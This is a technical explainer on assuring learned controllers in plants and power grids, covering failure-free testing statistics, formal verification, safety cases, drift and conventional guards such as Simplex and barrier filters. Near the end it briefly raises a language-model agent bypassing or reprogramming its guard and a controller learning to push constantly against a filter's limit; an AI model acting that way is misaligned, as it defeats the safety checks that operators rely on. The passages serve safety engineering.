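If a learned controller saves a few per cent of a plant's energy, those savings have to cover the cost of its assurance, which is the work of producing evidence that it is reliable enough for its function. The most direct evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. Testing a modest reliability claim this way takes hours or weeks, but testing the strictest would take thousands of years. Engineers therefore look for other evidence, most of which is easier to get for conventional controllers than for learned ones.

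### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a shutdown system fails on a fraction p of demands, and engineers test it on n independent demands. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. A system with a PFD of 0.001 would pass 100 tests about 90% of the time, so 100 successes are weak evidence that its PFD is any lower. To claim a PFD of at most p with 95% confidence, engineers need enough tests that a worse system would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

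(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For equipment in continuous use with a constant failure rate λ, the same reasoning gives a failure-free time of about 3/λ.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| PFD of at most 0.1 | 30 demands |
| PFD of at most 0.01 | 300 demands |
| PFD of at most 0.001 | 3,000 demands |
| PFD of at most 0.0001 | 30,000 demands |
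| At most 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years on one unit |
| At most 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years on one unit |

The four PFD values are the upper limits of SIL 1 to SIL 4. An owner who adds a conventional guard may only need to show that the learned system meets one of the less strict limits.

The overpressure shutdown (d) gets one real demand every ten years, so 3,000 of them would take 30,000 years. But engineers can simulate a pressure rise on a test rig. If each test takes 10 minutes, 3,000 tests take 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous running, and 30,000 take about seven months.

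A good system can still fail such a test. If the true PFD is 0.0001, ten times better than the claim of 0.001, the system has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 demands. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 demands. If the engineers change the system to correct the fault, it counts as a new system and testing starts again from zero.

Column temperature control (b) runs continuously, so each column provides only one hour of evidence per hour of operation. Under IEC 61511, engineers assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system. A learned controller would need 34 failure-free years on one column to support even that figure by testing alone. Yokogawa's controller ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, in its first trial. Even if it made no dangerous errors, the trial supports only a claim of at most one such failure every 280 hours.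 The true rate may be far lower, but 35 days is too short to show it. A hundred similar columns running the same controller would accumulate evidence a hundred times faster, but would still need 34 years to reach 30 million hours.

### Where the assumptions fail for a learned system

The formula treats failure as random, but a network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so it fails on the same inputs every time. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separately objects to borrowing failure rates from hardware engineering. Hardware parts wear out at random, but software fails because of design errors, which a failure rate doesn't help anyone find.

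The objection is right about finding errors, but a failure probability can still be meaningful because the plant supplies the inputs more or less at random. The network's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the total probability of the demands it gets wrong. The PFD therefore describes the network in a particular plant and can change when the plant does, even if the network stays the same.

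This makes the choice of test cases critical. Suppose 2% of real overpressure demands come from a loss of cooling, and a shutdown network misses one in ten of those but handles all other demands correctly. If the test set contains no loss of cooling, the network passes all 3,000 tests, which appears to support a claimed PFD of 0.001. Its true PFD is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, twice the claim. If an ageing pump later raises the share of cooling failures to 10%, the PFD becomes 0.01. A pressure relay is much less exposed to this problem because it responds to the pressure itself, whatever the cause.

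The test cases must also be independent. A team testing a switching policy for (c) could take 3,000 grid states from the control centre's records at five-minute intervals, but these would cover little more than ten days of one season. If the policy handles one state correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, so the 3,000 cases are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

Testers also have to recognise a wrong answer. That is easy for (d), where the valve either should have closed or should not have. For (c), someone has to work out whether the policy's action was safe, and perhaps whether a much better one existed, which may take longer than running the policy. Finally, the formula assumes that the system stays the same, but owners often retrain learned systems.

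### Testing for very high reliability

Researchers worked out these limits for conventional software in the early 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a typical aviation target, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average about once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years.

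One proposed shortcut was to find and fix bugs, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the recorded chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% by the time the programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

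Butler and Finelli allow an exception for functions that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test. A shutdown function benefits from this exception because it is rarely called on, but a column controller that adjusts a valve every second does not.

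Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed beforehand with what the test showed. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further time t after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

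The usual reply is that engineers are never completely ignorant. They know who built the system, how, and how well similar ones have worked, so they should need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle and calculate how much it helps. In the simplest version of their formula, prior knowledge counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, and the chance of surviving a further time t becomes

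(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

The even-odds time to the next failure is then b + t₀. For that time to be a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, b must be 999,000. The observer must therefore have put the even-odds time at 999,000 hours before the test, which adds only the remaining 1,000.

Prior evidence is more useful for moderate claims. Suppose a shutdown program either has no dangerous faults or fails at least once in 1,000 demands. Engineers who are 90% sure before testing that it has no dangerous faults will be 95% sure after about 750 failure-free demands. If they start at 50%, they need about 2,900, which is hardly fewer than the 3,000 in the table. To benefit from the shorter test, engineers need a good reason to start at 90%. Inspection and proof may provide that reason for a short program. Starting at 90% is much harder to justify for a neural network, which only approximates the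 right answers and which its developers usually expect to be wrong on some inputs.

A good record in earlier projects doesn't give such confidence either. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is 11/12, or 92%, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. This also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity.

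According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but the standard's writers concede in another part that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Developers of critical conventional software therefore rely heavily on inspecting the design and checking its logic.

### Why conventional control is cheaper to assure

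A shutdown program might read three pressure switches, an emergency button and a reset button. It trips when two of the three switches detect high pressure or when someone presses the emergency button, and it remembers whether it has tripped. Five on/off inputs and one remembered state give 2⁶ = 64 cases. An engineer can write down the right answer for each and test them all in a day. The remaining risk is mostly that a sensor, the logic hardware or a valve breaks, which engineers can estimate from failure records and reduce by regular testing.

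Real safety programs have far more inputs. *Use of formal methods to verify PLC code* (Fernández Adiego) describes one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that protects a facility for testing magnets. Its 2,000 lines of code have 240 on/off inputs, which makes about 10⁷² combinations. That is too many to test one at a time, but a model checker can cover them all by reasoning about the program's logic. The engineer states a requirement, such as "the magnet never receives power while the door is open", and the software either proves that no combination of inputs can violate it or produces a combination that does. Checking each requirement took one or two minutes of computing. Checks on a magnet-test safety system found 14 problems, six of which the team's tests could not have found, according to slides from CERN (2016).

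CERN later did the same for GSI, a research centre in Darmstadt that is building a particle accelerator with a system that keeps people out of areas where the beam is running. The system's program is hard to test because GSI can configure it in a huge number of ways for different areas. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) explain how three independent teams divided the work. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another CERN team checked it with PLCverif, CERN's own model-checking tool. Whenever the program and the requirements disagreed, the teams worked out which was wrong, corrected it and ran the check again.

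*Working Together for Safer Systems* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues) reports 26 disagreements for the part of the program that stops the beam. Eight were errors in the program. In nine, the program did what the safety engineers wanted, but the written requirement was wrong or incomplete. The other nine were minor errors in the documents, such as a misspelled variable name.

Incomplete requirements are the most common kind of disagreement in CERN's projects. For example, the requirements may be to switch an output on when one signal arrives and off when another does, with no rule for when both arrive together. The program has to do one or the other, and the check reveals that nobody decided which. This check is possible only when someone has written down what the system should do. Companies often choose a learned system because nobody can write complete rules for the function,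 so the developers have much less to check it against.

Most of the effort goes into preparing the check. The accelerator program used ready-made functions from Siemens whose code the company keeps secret, so the CERN team had to work out how they behaved. The team simulated each function, recorded how its outputs changed over time, wrote their own version and checked it against the recordings. Modelling one function, which monitors whether equipment has responded to a command, took about 100 lines of code and six spreadsheets of 25 time steps each. CERN can reuse these models in later projects.

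Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call the service cost-effective, but they give no person-hours or prices for the accelerator project, so the project doesn't show how much cheaper conventional control is to assure. The money paid for a check that covers every input and configuration in the model. The result still depends on the requirements being right, the checking tool being free of bugs, and the team's versions of the secret functions matching the originals outside the simulated cases.

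### Mathematical verification of neural networks

Engineers can also prove some facts about a neural network. Many networks consist of units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given pattern of units that are on (outputting a positive sum) or off (outputting zero), the network is a linear formula, and an optimiser can find its largest and smallest outputs. A verification program works through the possible patterns and discards large groups that cannot break the requirement. This is difficult because the number of patterns can double with each added unit.

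CERN tried this on a function much like (b). Cooling towers at the Large Hadron Collider have to keep water within a strict temperature range while using as little energy as possible. Model predictive control can do this but needs more memory and computing power than an ordinary industrial controller has, so engineers trained a small network to imitate it. The network chooses one of three operating modes and a fan speed. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) describes a preliminary version with four hidden layers of eight units. Even these 32 units have up to 4.3 billion on/off patterns.

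The team wrote six properties to check. One required the fan to run at 60 to 100% of full speed whenever the tower is in ventilation mode, and another required the tower to stay in ventilation mode if all the temperatures rise. A third concerned whether a slight change in the inputs could change the mode. The dedicated network verifier they chose could handle only one output at a time, so they had to split the network in two. As a result, the verifier could not check the fan-speed rule, which involves both the mode and the speed. They also had to leave out the last mathematical step of the mode calculation because the verifier did not support it. Two other network verifiers did not work because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

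The team also used CERN's ordinary model checker on the controller code itself. This method is slower in principle but covers errors that arise when the industrial computer runs the network, such as a number too large for its memory. According to later slides from CERN, the network had not yet been deployed.

For a network this small, testing every input is an alternative to verification. The model checker read each of three temperatures to one decimal place. If each covered a range of five degrees, there would be only 132,651 (51³) combinations to test. Verification is more valuable for networks with dozens of inputs, but those networks are usually larger and harder to verify.

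On the grid, verification would suit the networks that imitate power-flow optimisers, since their answers may slightly overload a line. A verifier can represent each unit with a yes/no variable and search for the worst overload over a range of demands, such as every town using between 80% and 120% of its normal power. The average overload in testing might be 0.1% of a line's rating, while the search might find one of 12%. A grid operator could use the larger figure to set a safety margin.

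The proof would cover only what the engineers put into the calculation. Verifiers work best with linear equations, so engineers would probably use simplified power-flow equations that ignore voltage changes, and the real line could overload despite the proof. A network with 150 units has up to 10⁴⁵ patterns, so the verifier may run out of time or use approximations that can fail to confirm a true property. A switching policy for (c) would be even harder to verify, because it reads thousands of measurements and chooses among thousands of actions.

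Even after a network is proved robust around an input, someone still has to show that its answer there is right. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define a certificate as a distance around one input within which the network's answer does not change. Suppose a vessel must shut down at 18 bar, and a network reading 19 bar decides not to act. A certificate of 0.3 bar would prove that the network makes the same wrong decision everywhere from 18.7 to 19.3 bar.

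If there is a known limit on how steeply a system's output can change, each test also limits what the output can be at nearby inputs. For example, a valve controller might read one temperature and have an output that can change by at most 4 percentage points per degree. If it is tested every half degree, every temperature in the tested range is within a quarter of a degree of a test, so every untested output is within 1 percentage point of a tested one. With ten sensors, such a grid would need too many tests to be practical.

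All of these proofs concern the network's output. To prove that the column stays below its pressure limit, engineers would also need a model of how the column responds, and the proof would be only as good as that model. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that proofs about conventional software have the same problem, since they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings.

### From model error to the chance of an accident

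Developers usually report a learned system's accuracy on test data, while safety engineers need a PFD or a failure rate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, of the train maker Alstom, explain that AI developers typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, far short of what any SIL requires. They add that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. A controller that makes a decision every second and is right 99% of the time makes 36 wrong decisions an hour. Most may be harmless, so engineers have to work out which errors, in which combinations, would cause an accident.

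Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from aviation. A camera on a taxiing aircraft takes 12 images as it approaches a "no entry" sign, and a neural network looks for the sign in each. The system warns the pilot if the network finds it in at least six images. The safety analysis allows the system to miss 2 signs in 10,000. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the others, the system fails when there are seven or more misses:

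P(failure) = Σ (12 choose k) · m^k · (1 − m)^(12 − k), for k = 7 to 12

The failure probability equals 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin by requiring m to be at most 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that is right only 90% of the time can therefore be good enough, provided its misses are independent.

Pai then calculates how much test data this needs. To keep the measured error rate within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ, a standard inequality asks for

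n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the inequality requires 26,393 independent images. Halving ε would require four times as many. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other methods could justify a smaller number.

The weak point is the assumption that images are independent, since 12 images of the same sign in the same weather are very similar. Suppose that fog makes the network miss every image on 1% of approaches, and that it misses 9% of images otherwise. Its average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement. But the system fails on every foggy approach, or 100 in 10,000, which is 50 times the limit. Pai accepts that real images are not independent and uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic sequences. Showing directly that the system meets the 2-in-10,000 target would take 15,000 independent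 approaches without a missed sign, by the formula for failure-free testing.

A plant that averages 12 readings before a shutdown faces the same problem if a sensor sticks, because all 12 readings are then wrong. The target in Pai's example is also modest, since the pilot is the main protection and the system is only a backup.

### Structured safety arguments

No single test or proof covers everything, so developers combine them in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, has six stages. Developers define the learned component's role in the system, set its safety requirements, and justify the data. They then justify how they trained the model, verify it against the requirements, and show that it still works once installed.

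For a shutdown network (d), the first stage would take the required PFD from the plant's hazard analysis. The second might turn it into a maximum miss rate for each cause of overpressure. The data stage would then reveal that the test set in the earlier example contained no loss-of-cooling cases. The main benefit of the method is that developers must connect each requirement to data and results, which gives an assessor something specific to challenge.

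A complete argument can still rest on weak evidence. AMLAS sets out what developers must justify but leaves them to choose a sufficient miss rate or test set. Pai finds the same gap in earlier work on safety cases for machine learning, which calls for valid safety metrics without showing how to derive them. The aviation calculation is one way to fill this gap for a system that gives a single yes/no answer. A similar calculation for a switching policy for (c) would be harder, because the policy's errors range from slightly wasteful to disastrous and depend on what the grid does next.

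Khlaaf argues that any such assessment needs a defined operating envelope, the conditions under which the system should work. Without one, nobody can tell whether the test data are representative. A column controller might have an envelope of feed flows between 60 and 110% of normal, with all temperature sensors working. A narrow envelope takes less testing, but the plant has to detect when it leaves the envelope and have another controller ready.

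### Drift and retraining

Operating conditions change even when the model stays the same. A refinery switches to a different crude oil, a sensor ages, or households install solar panels and change the demand for grid power. Such changes can cause drift, which means that the system's inputs have moved away from those in its training data. Old test results are then weaker evidence of reliability, because they describe the earlier conditions. A grid operator can test a new demand forecast on ten years of past days within minutes, but the oldest days may come from a grid with few batteries or solar panels.

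Plants can monitor their inputs for drift, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe detecting it as feasible. Waiting for failures to reveal a drop in reliability would be far too slow for a shutdown system. If its probability of failure on demand worsened from 0.001 to 0.01 and demands came once every ten years, the first failure would come after about 1,000 years on average.

Retraining the model on recent data, the obvious remedy, creates a new system. When programmers change one module of a conventional program, they can often show that the others are unaffected and check only the part that changed. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, and an update that improves its response to the new crude oil may worsen its response to a cooling failure. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that confidence returns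 only after the software has run for a long time without trouble. The table shows what an owner can reasonably keep.

| Evidence | Same model, plant has changed | Model retrained, plant unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and required PFD | Needs review | Still valid |
| Test rig and scenarios | Need new scenarios for the new conditions | Reusable, except for scenarios that developers used in retraining |
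| Failure-free test results | Valid only for conditions that still occur | Count starts again |
| Proofs about the network | Still true, but may not cover the new range of inputs | Developers must repeat them |
| Evidence about separate conventional equipment | Needs review | Still valid |

If the old model failed on a scenario and the developers added it to the training data, the new model's success on it shows only that the model has learned that case. The developers need new scenarios to test whether it can also handle similar ones.

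Results from the old version may count as prior evidence for the new one, but the earlier calculation shows that they reduce testing much only when confidence is already high. An owner claiming a PFD of 0.001 for each new version would therefore need about 3,000 fresh demands each time. At 10 minutes per demand, retraining every quarter takes 2,000 rig hours a year, and retraining every month takes 6,000. A claim of 0.0001 takes 5,000 hours per version, so one rig could support only one update a year. The networks in the commercial cooling trials retrained every day, which would leave too little time for either test.

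Testing is only part of the recurring cost. When drift takes a model outside its original envelope, the owner also has to revise the envelope and get the change accepted. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues call this "costly and long" but give no figures. An owner can avoid it by freezing the model and withdrawing it when conditions change too much, but then loses the savings while the fallback is in control. Conventional controllers also need retuning as a plant ages, but for a temperature loop, an engineer usually adjusts three constants whose effects are well understood.

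## Putting conventional limits around a learned controller

The main advantage of a separate conventional guard is that evidence about its safety stays valid when developers retrain the learned controller. Engineers base the safety argument on the guard and use the learned controller to achieve savings. The guard can impose fixed limits, switch to a simpler controller in time to keep the system safe, or make small corrections to each action.

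Most of the examples below use the column from function (b). Suppose its emergency shutdown acts at 18 bar. The pressure holds steady when the steam valve is 50% open, and it rises 0.1 bar a minute for each percentage point above that.

### Fixed limits on the output

The simplest guard is a clamp. A few lines of conventional code keep the valve position between, say, 40 and 60%, whatever position the learned controller outputs. Engineers can verify this code without knowing anything about the controller.

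Choosing the range is harder. At 60% the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute, so a column at 15 bar would reach the shutdown limit in three minutes, even though the controller stayed within its permitted range. A clamp at 50% would prevent this, but it would also stop the controller from adding heat when the column is too cold. A fixed limit has to be safe in the plant's worst possible state, so it is too strict in most others.

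For the demand forecast (a), a grid operator could keep the learned forecast within 5% of the conventional one. On a 50,000 MW day, the learned model could then shift the schedule by at most 2,500 MW. But the limit also restricts the learned forecast on unusual days when the conventional one is badly wrong.

For the overpressure shutdown (d), engineers can have a relay trip the plant at 18 bar regardless of the network's output, and allow the network only to trip it earlier. If the network misses a dangerous pattern, the relay still protects the plant as well as before. If the network trips the plant unnecessarily, the plant loses production. ISO/IEC assigns usage level C to AI that adds risk reduction in this way and whose failure is not critical.

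### Switching to a simple controller in time

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers and update control software on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Its use has since spread to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026).

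The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. On the column, the safe controller might close the steam valve, but the heat already inside keeps the pressure rising. Suppose the rise slows evenly to zero over two minutes. If the pressure is climbing by 0.6 bar a minute at the switch, it will gain another 0.6 bar. A monitor that checks every 10 seconds may also detect a crossing up to 0.1 bar late, so its switching threshold has to be no higher than 17.3 bar. If the pressure is climbing by only 0.2 bar a minute, the threshold can be about 17.7 bar.

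For more complicated plants, engineers use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the plant could reach within a given time. The monitor switches to the safe controller when those states come too close to the unsafe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller does not have to perform as well as the learned one. It may waste steam and make poor product, as long as it keeps the column safe.

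Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a version with several safe controllers on mobile robots. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned to imitate example behaviour. But a robot can usually stop, so its safe controller is easier to design than one for a grid.

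### Correcting each action as little as possible

Simplex takes control away from the learned controller completely, while a control-barrier filter leaves it in control and changes only the part of each action that would be unsafe.

Engineers first choose a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive when the plant is safe and negative when it is not. They also need equations for how the state changes under an action u, in the form dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

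∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, a plant that starts in the safe set stays there. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the learned controller's output.

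On the column, engineers might set the filter's limit at 17 bar to leave room below the shutdown. With p for the pressure and u for the valve opening in per cent, h = 17 − p and dp/dt = 0.1(u − 50). If they choose α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

u ≤ 50 + 5(17 − p)

| Pressure | Safety margin h | Highest opening allowed | Result if the controller requests 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bar | 2 bar | 60% | 58% |
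| 16 bar | 1 bar | 55% | 55% |
| 16.8 bar | 0.2 bar | 51% | 51% |
| 17 bar | 0 | 50% | 50% |

At 15 bar the filter leaves the controller's request unchanged. Closer to the limit it reduces the request, and at 17 bar it allows no further rise in pressure. Unlike a clamp, it lets the controller open the valve wide whenever the pressure is low.

This example assumes the valve affects the pressure immediately. Grid commands usually work through a chain of slower devices, so the filter has to act before the margin starts to shrink. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, handle this by stacking several such conditions, three for generator speed and four or five for voltage.

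### What engineers still have to prove

With a guard in place, engineers can assume that the learned controller might request anything. They no longer have to prove that its training data covered every situation, that small input changes don't change its output, or that a new version behaves like the old one. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller "is not required to provide guarantees".

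The proof moves to the guard, and it has several parts:

- The sensors and the plant model are accurate to within a stated error.
- The guard can keep the plant safe from every state in which it may have to intervene, under every disturbance in a stated range and with the actual strength of the valves or inverters.
- It always finishes its calculation in time.
- The learned controller cannot delay, reprogram or bypass it.

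The last point matters most for a language-model agent, which may be able to write files or change settings. Al-Refai and colleagues found only limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring among agents for power systems and three other fields, so owners shouldn't assume that a vendor's agent comes with this kind of guard.

### How a learned controller can still erode safety

Many owners will prefer to skip the guard and rely on the plant's existing shutdown system. That system is already certified, and the learned controller cannot touch it. But the number of accidents also depends on how often the shutdown has to act, by the same multiplication from Jahanian as in the earlier valve example:

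hazardous events per year = demands per year × PFD of the shutdown system

Suppose the shutdown has a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band, and the pressure reaches the limit once every ten years on average under the old controller. A learned controller that runs closer to the limit, or occasionally acts unexpectedly, might raise that to once a year.

| Arrangement | Demands on the shutdown per year | Hazardous events per year | Average interval |
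|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Learned controller | 1 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Learned controller with a guard that fails one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |

The learned controller makes a hazardous event ten times as likely, even though the shutdown system is unchanged and its certificate is still correct. To cancel the increase without a guard, the owner would need a shutdown system with a PFD of 0.0005, which means moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3. A modest guard has the same effect if it is independent of both the controller and the shutdown system.

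In its guidance on control systems, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises designers to take an ordinary control system's failure rate and failure modes into account if its failures can raise the demand rate on a safety system. The fact that a learned controller doesn't perform a safety function is therefore not a sufficient reason to leave it out of the hazard analysis.

### How much credit the standards allow

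IEC 61508 sets the same minimum as IEC 61511 for the failure rate that engineers may assume for an ordinary control system. Most companies round it to 0.1 dangerous failures a year. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who sits on a committee that works on the standard, considers the figure pessimistic for ordinary loops. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, more than plants usually see. Marszal still defends the figure, partly because companies often change their control loops without a formal review. An owner who claims a lower failure rate has to design and maintain the loop as a SIL 1 controller.

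The figure of 0.1 a year is the lowest engineers may assume, but it does not show that any particular controller achieves it. For ordinary loops, decades of use make it a cautious assumption. A learned controller has no such record, and if its owner retrains it every quarter, it changes far more often than an ordinary loop does. If a simulation suggests one demand a year, the hazard analysis should use that rate.

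The tenfold cap on credit for the ordinary control system also applies to a guard that runs in it. Kenexis explains that if the control system caused the problem, the owner may count only one protection layer in that system. In Marszal's example, a heater's control loop fails and cuts off the liquid flowing through the heater's tubes, which could then melt. The control system could turn down the flame or sound an alarm for an operator to act on, but the owner may count only one of these. Turning down the flame would probably not count, because it relies on the failed loop's flow sensor.

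The same restrictions would apply to a guard for the learned column controller. The guard needs its own pressure sensor, input and output cards, and means of cutting the steam, and may share only the central processor with the controller. A standby processor doesn't make the guard independent, because the changeover never happens if the first processor fails to detect a fault. If the guard has to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten, it becomes a safety function with a safety integrity level (SIL), and the owner has to build it to the full standard.

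### Wrong sensors, wrong models and tight limits

A proof about a guard holds only if the guard's measurements and equations are close enough to reality. If the pressure gauge reads 1 bar low, the filter in the example holds the column at an indicated 17 bar while the true pressure is 18, and the shutdown has to act. The filter's equation can also go out of date. If the cooling water gets warmer, the pressure might hold steady at 44% steam instead of 50%. A controller that keeps requesting more steam could then push the pressure towards 18.2 bar, even though the filter calculates every limit correctly from its old equation.

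Some filters also need a signal's rate of change. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating this rate directly from measured grid frequency can amplify measurement noise. Smoothing the signal reduces the noise but makes the filter react later.

Engineers can add margins for such errors. To allow for both the faulty gauge and the warmer water, they would have to lower the filter's limit from 17 bar to just under 15.8 bar. At 15 bar, the largest opening allowed would then fall from 60% to 54%. If the savings come from moves between 54% and 60%, this margin would remove them.

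Simplex has a similar problem when engineers can't prove that the plant can recover from every state from which it actually can. If the column can recover from 17.3 bar but they can only prove it for 16, the monitor has to switch to the conventional controller at 16. Jäger and colleagues say the main controller's freedom is limited by how tightly engineers can calculate the recoverable region. Suppose a learned controller saves 4% of the steam, but the conventional controller is in charge 30% of the time. The saving falls to 2.8%, before counting any product spoiled at each changeover. The two controllers may also alternate rapidly near the boundary. A common remedy is to return control to the learned controller only after the plant has been well inside its limits for some time.

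Owners should therefore count how often the guard intervenes. Each intervention is a demand on the guard, so the earlier formula applies. If a guard that fails one time in ten has to act ten times a year, the shutdown again faces one demand a year, and the guard adds no protection. The count also gives an early warning, because interventions, unlike accidents, are frequent enough to measure. If the design assumed one intervention a year, three or more in a single quarter would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Three would be a good reason to withdraw the learned controller and look for drift, a bad retraining or a faulty sensor.

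Training can also cause frequent interventions. If developers train a controller with the filter in place and never penalise interventions, it can learn to push against the limit constantly, because the filter prevents the consequences.

### Tests on simulated grids

In 2026, two groups tested barrier filters on detailed power grid simulations. Both put the filters around conventional controllers, so the tests show what a filter can do but not how often a learned controller would need it.

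*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) tests filters for inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. The researchers added a filter to each inverter site on a standard test grid with 39 buses, or connection points. Each filter measures the local frequency and requests extra power when it falls too fast. When demand suddenly rose by a total of 525 MW, the frequency at several inverter sites fell more than 0.07 Hz below normal without the filters. With them, it stayed within that limit at every site.

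The filters failed when the inverters ran out of power. After the researchers capped the available output, two sites reached the cap and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. Filters with response times up to about 12 milliseconds prevented all violations, but slower ones let the frequency fall too far. This happened at shorter delays in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design, which is a good reason to test a filter on a more realistic model than the one used to design it.

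Albustami and colleagues tested larger disturbances, with a voltage band of 5% either side of normal and a frequency band of 0.5 Hz.

| Test grid and disturbance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Four generators; demand rises 5%, filter supervises voltage and frequency | Voltage leaves its band | Both stay within their bands |
| Four generators; one disconnects | Frequency leaves its band | Frequency still leaves it, by slightly less |
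| 39 buses; demand rises 15% | Voltage leaves its band | Worst violation about 5.6 times smaller |
| 39 buses; demand rises 20% | Voltage collapses after 2.6 seconds | No collapse during the 3.8 seconds simulated, but voltage leaves its band |

In three of the four cases, the filter reduced the harm but did not keep the grid within its limits, because the generators could not respond strongly enough. The calculations were also sometimes too slow. In the hardest case, each step had to finish within 20 milliseconds. The average was 15, but the slowest step took 87.

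The group also used reachability analysis to prove safety in advance. On the 39-bus grid, they proved in about eight minutes that the frequency stays within its band when demand rises by 2%, even if the forecast of that rise is off by 1%. Their method assumes the filter is either idle or free to send any command within its limits. The proof therefore covers disturbances so mild that the grid would have stayed safe without the filter. A preliminary attempt on a 140-bus grid did not finish in a practical time, and real transmission grids can have thousands of buses.

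### Grids without a harmless off state

A guard on a process plant can usually rely on a safe state, since closing the feed and cutting the heat stops most columns from becoming more dangerous. But HSE describes some protective actions that have to keep working, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical to slow a reaction, and these depend on power and other supplies.

On a grid, switching equipment off often moves the problem elsewhere. Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 500 MW, carry 400 MW each. If a guard disconnects one as a precaution, the other two must carry 600 MW each, or 120% of their rating. By the earlier heating formula, they would sag dangerously after about 26 minutes. If one then trips, the last line must carry 1,200 MW, or 240% of its rating. Frequency and voltage problems can spread in the same way. Albustami and colleagues note that large deviations can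 trip protection relays, disconnect equipment over a wide area and cause a blackout.

A guard for line switching (c) therefore needs a working alternative to any action it rejects. It can check each proposed switching action with a conventional power-flow calculation and reject any that would overload another line, but the original line is still heating up after a rejection. The alternative could be a switching plan that dispatchers approved in advance, a shift of production between power stations or, as a last resort, disconnecting some customers. Each alternative needs its own check against the present state of the grid, because a plan that was safe in the morning may not be safe once another line is out for repair.

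Shifting production is the easiest of these to combine with a barrier filter. In a simplified grid model, the flow on each line is a linear function of the commands that the central control system sends to power stations. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* proposes a filter that adjusts those commands whenever a line is about to exceed its limit. Breakers are less suitable because they are either open or closed, so a filter can't make a switching action slightly smaller.

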